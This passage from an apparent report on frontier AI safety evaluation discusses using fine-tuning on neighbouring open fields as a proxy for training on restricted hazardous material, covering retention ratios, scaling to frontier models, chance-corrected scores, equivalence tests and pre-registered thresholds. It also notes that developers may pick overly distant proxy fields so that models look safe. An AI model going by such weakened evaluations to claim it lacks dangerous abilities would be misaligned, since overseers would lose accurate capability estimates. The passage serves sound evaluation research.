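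Some developers already leave a margin for later gains. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety policies, gave one developer 25% for explaining how it accounts for later improvements. The policy includes a "safety buffer" and more frequent testing if progress exceeds it, but according to the assessment, it should explain in more detail how the developer made sure the buffer was wide enough. Transfer experiments could provide a minimum size for the buffer. In the invented example, it should be at least 6 points, because open training added that much.

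### From small models to frontier models

Almost all the measured ratios come from models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, and the filtering experiments used models of 7 billion or fewer. These measurements are hard to repeat on the strongest models, partly because those models already score nearly the maximum on the usual tests. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question version of GPQA, and that the five other models in the comparison scored between 92.6% and 95.3%. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the page *GPT-6 Astra* on the benchmarking site Artificial Analysis.

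A score of 96% leaves about eight wrong answers. If training on a neighbouring field corrected two of them and training on the target field corrected four, the ratio would be 0.5, but one more or one fewer correction from the neighbouring field would change it to 0.75 or 0.25. Measuring transfer in frontier models will require harder tests, such as the newer science benchmarks GeneBench Pro and LifeSciBench. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 37.1% on the first and 60.3% on the second, which leaves room for both kinds of training to show an effect.

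Ratios measured in small models could be too high or too low for frontier models. Part of the transfer in small models came from learning to give a readable answer or to use ability they already had. Frontier models have had so much general training that they may have little of this left to gain, as the cybersecurity results for gpt-oss suggest. Their ratios would then mostly reflect shared knowledge and would be lower. But a stronger model may also work out facts about the target field from what it learns in the neighbouring one, which would raise the ratio. Gong and colleagues found that their largest model lost the least when it moved to a new field, but this is weak support for a higher ratio because they compared scores on different tests.

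None of the experiments described so far can show which effect is larger. A ratio from a 4-billion-parameter model is therefore a poor basis for a claim about a model that scores 96% on GPQA Diamond. Measuring the ratio for the same pair of fields at three or four model sizes would help. If it is stable or changes smoothly, an evaluator could extrapolate to larger models with some confidence.

### What a proxy study should report

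A reader can check the inference only if the study reports the numbers that go into it. At a minimum, these are:

- Several domain distances, for the open pairs as well as for the neighbour and the restricted target. A single distance may give a misleading match, so the study should say where the measures disagree.
- The result of training directly on an open target, with the same model, method and amount of training as the neighbour run. Without it there is no denominator and no ratio to borrow.
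- A chance-corrected score, together with the share of answers that were readable and the share that the model refused.
- A range for the retention ratio, and the lowest ratio at which the safety conclusion would still hold.

The correction for chance deserves some explanation. If guessing would score $c$, the corrected score is

$$S' = \frac{S - c}{1 - c}.$$

Correcting for guessing on a four-option test changes the scores of 30, 36 and 50 in the invented example to 7, 15 and 33. The lowest acceptable ratio is still 0.3, because the correction multiplies every gain by the same factor. The correction therefore mostly helps show that the model started only slightly above guessing. It does change the ratio when the starting score is below chance, as it was for Yang and colleagues' models on GPQA.

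Vaccaro and colleagues' statistical advice is also useful here, although they wrote it for experiments on people. Most research guards most carefully against false alarms, but in safety work, missing a real danger is worse. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a sample large enough to detect the smallest worrying effect 95% of the time. If the study finds no significant effect, they recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a limit set in advance. An ordinary test can be non-significant just because the sample was small.

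Suppose the lowest credible ratio in the invented example is 0.3. The limit is then a transfer gain of 6 points, which would put the target score at the concern level. With a standard error of 1.5 points, the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 2.5 points above the measured gain, so the evaluator could claim safety only if the measured gain were 3.5 points or less. A measured gain of 5 points would fail, even though it is below the limit.

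The evaluator also has to set these limits before seeing any results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes could keep secure registers of study plans, so that independent reviewers can check the plans while the methods stay confidential. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and leave them unchanged when a new model arrives. If new tests require changes, it suggests sharing the updated thresholds before any evaluation that uses them.

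### The case for and against proxies

Training on a neighbouring field as a proxy is usually better than testing only the released model. An evaluator who declares a model safe for open release on the basis of those tests alone assumes that training on the restricted material would add nothing. Even a poorly known retention ratio is better than that assumption. Proxy training also reveals abilities that the released model doesn't show, whether because of refusals or for other reasons. Outsiders can also repeat an experiment on open data, which they can't do with restricted data.

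A large gain from a proxy is strong evidence. If training on the neighbouring field had taken the invented model from 30 to 55, the model would already be above the concern level, and the evaluator could conclude that the inability argument had failed without using a retention ratio. A small gain is much harder to interpret, because the conclusion then depends on a borrowed ratio. Proxies are therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe, although developers mostly want them to show safety.

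A developer also has some incentive to choose a neighbour that is too distant, because it will show a small transfer gain, which is the result a developer hoping to release a model would like to see. A developer could do this without being dishonest, since there are usually several plausible neighbours and several ways of measuring distance. Having an outsider choose the neighbour, or at least object to the choice as METR did, would reduce the problem.

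Fields closer to the restricted one give better evidence, but experiments on them are more dangerous. The trained model may itself be hazardous, and so may the training data and a detailed description of the method. Wallace and colleagues kept the weights of their trained models private and described their procedure only in outline. This limits how far others can check the result, and making results checkable was one of the main reasons to use open data.

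Proxies also don't help once a model has crossed the threshold. *Safety cases for frontier AI* predicts that developers will rely on inability arguments only for a while, and will then argue that safeguards or the model's own behaviour will prevent harm. OpenAI has already reached that point in cybersecurity. It reports that GPT-6 Astra meets the Critical threshold, so training on neighbouring fields could not support a claim that this model is unable to do serious damage in that field.
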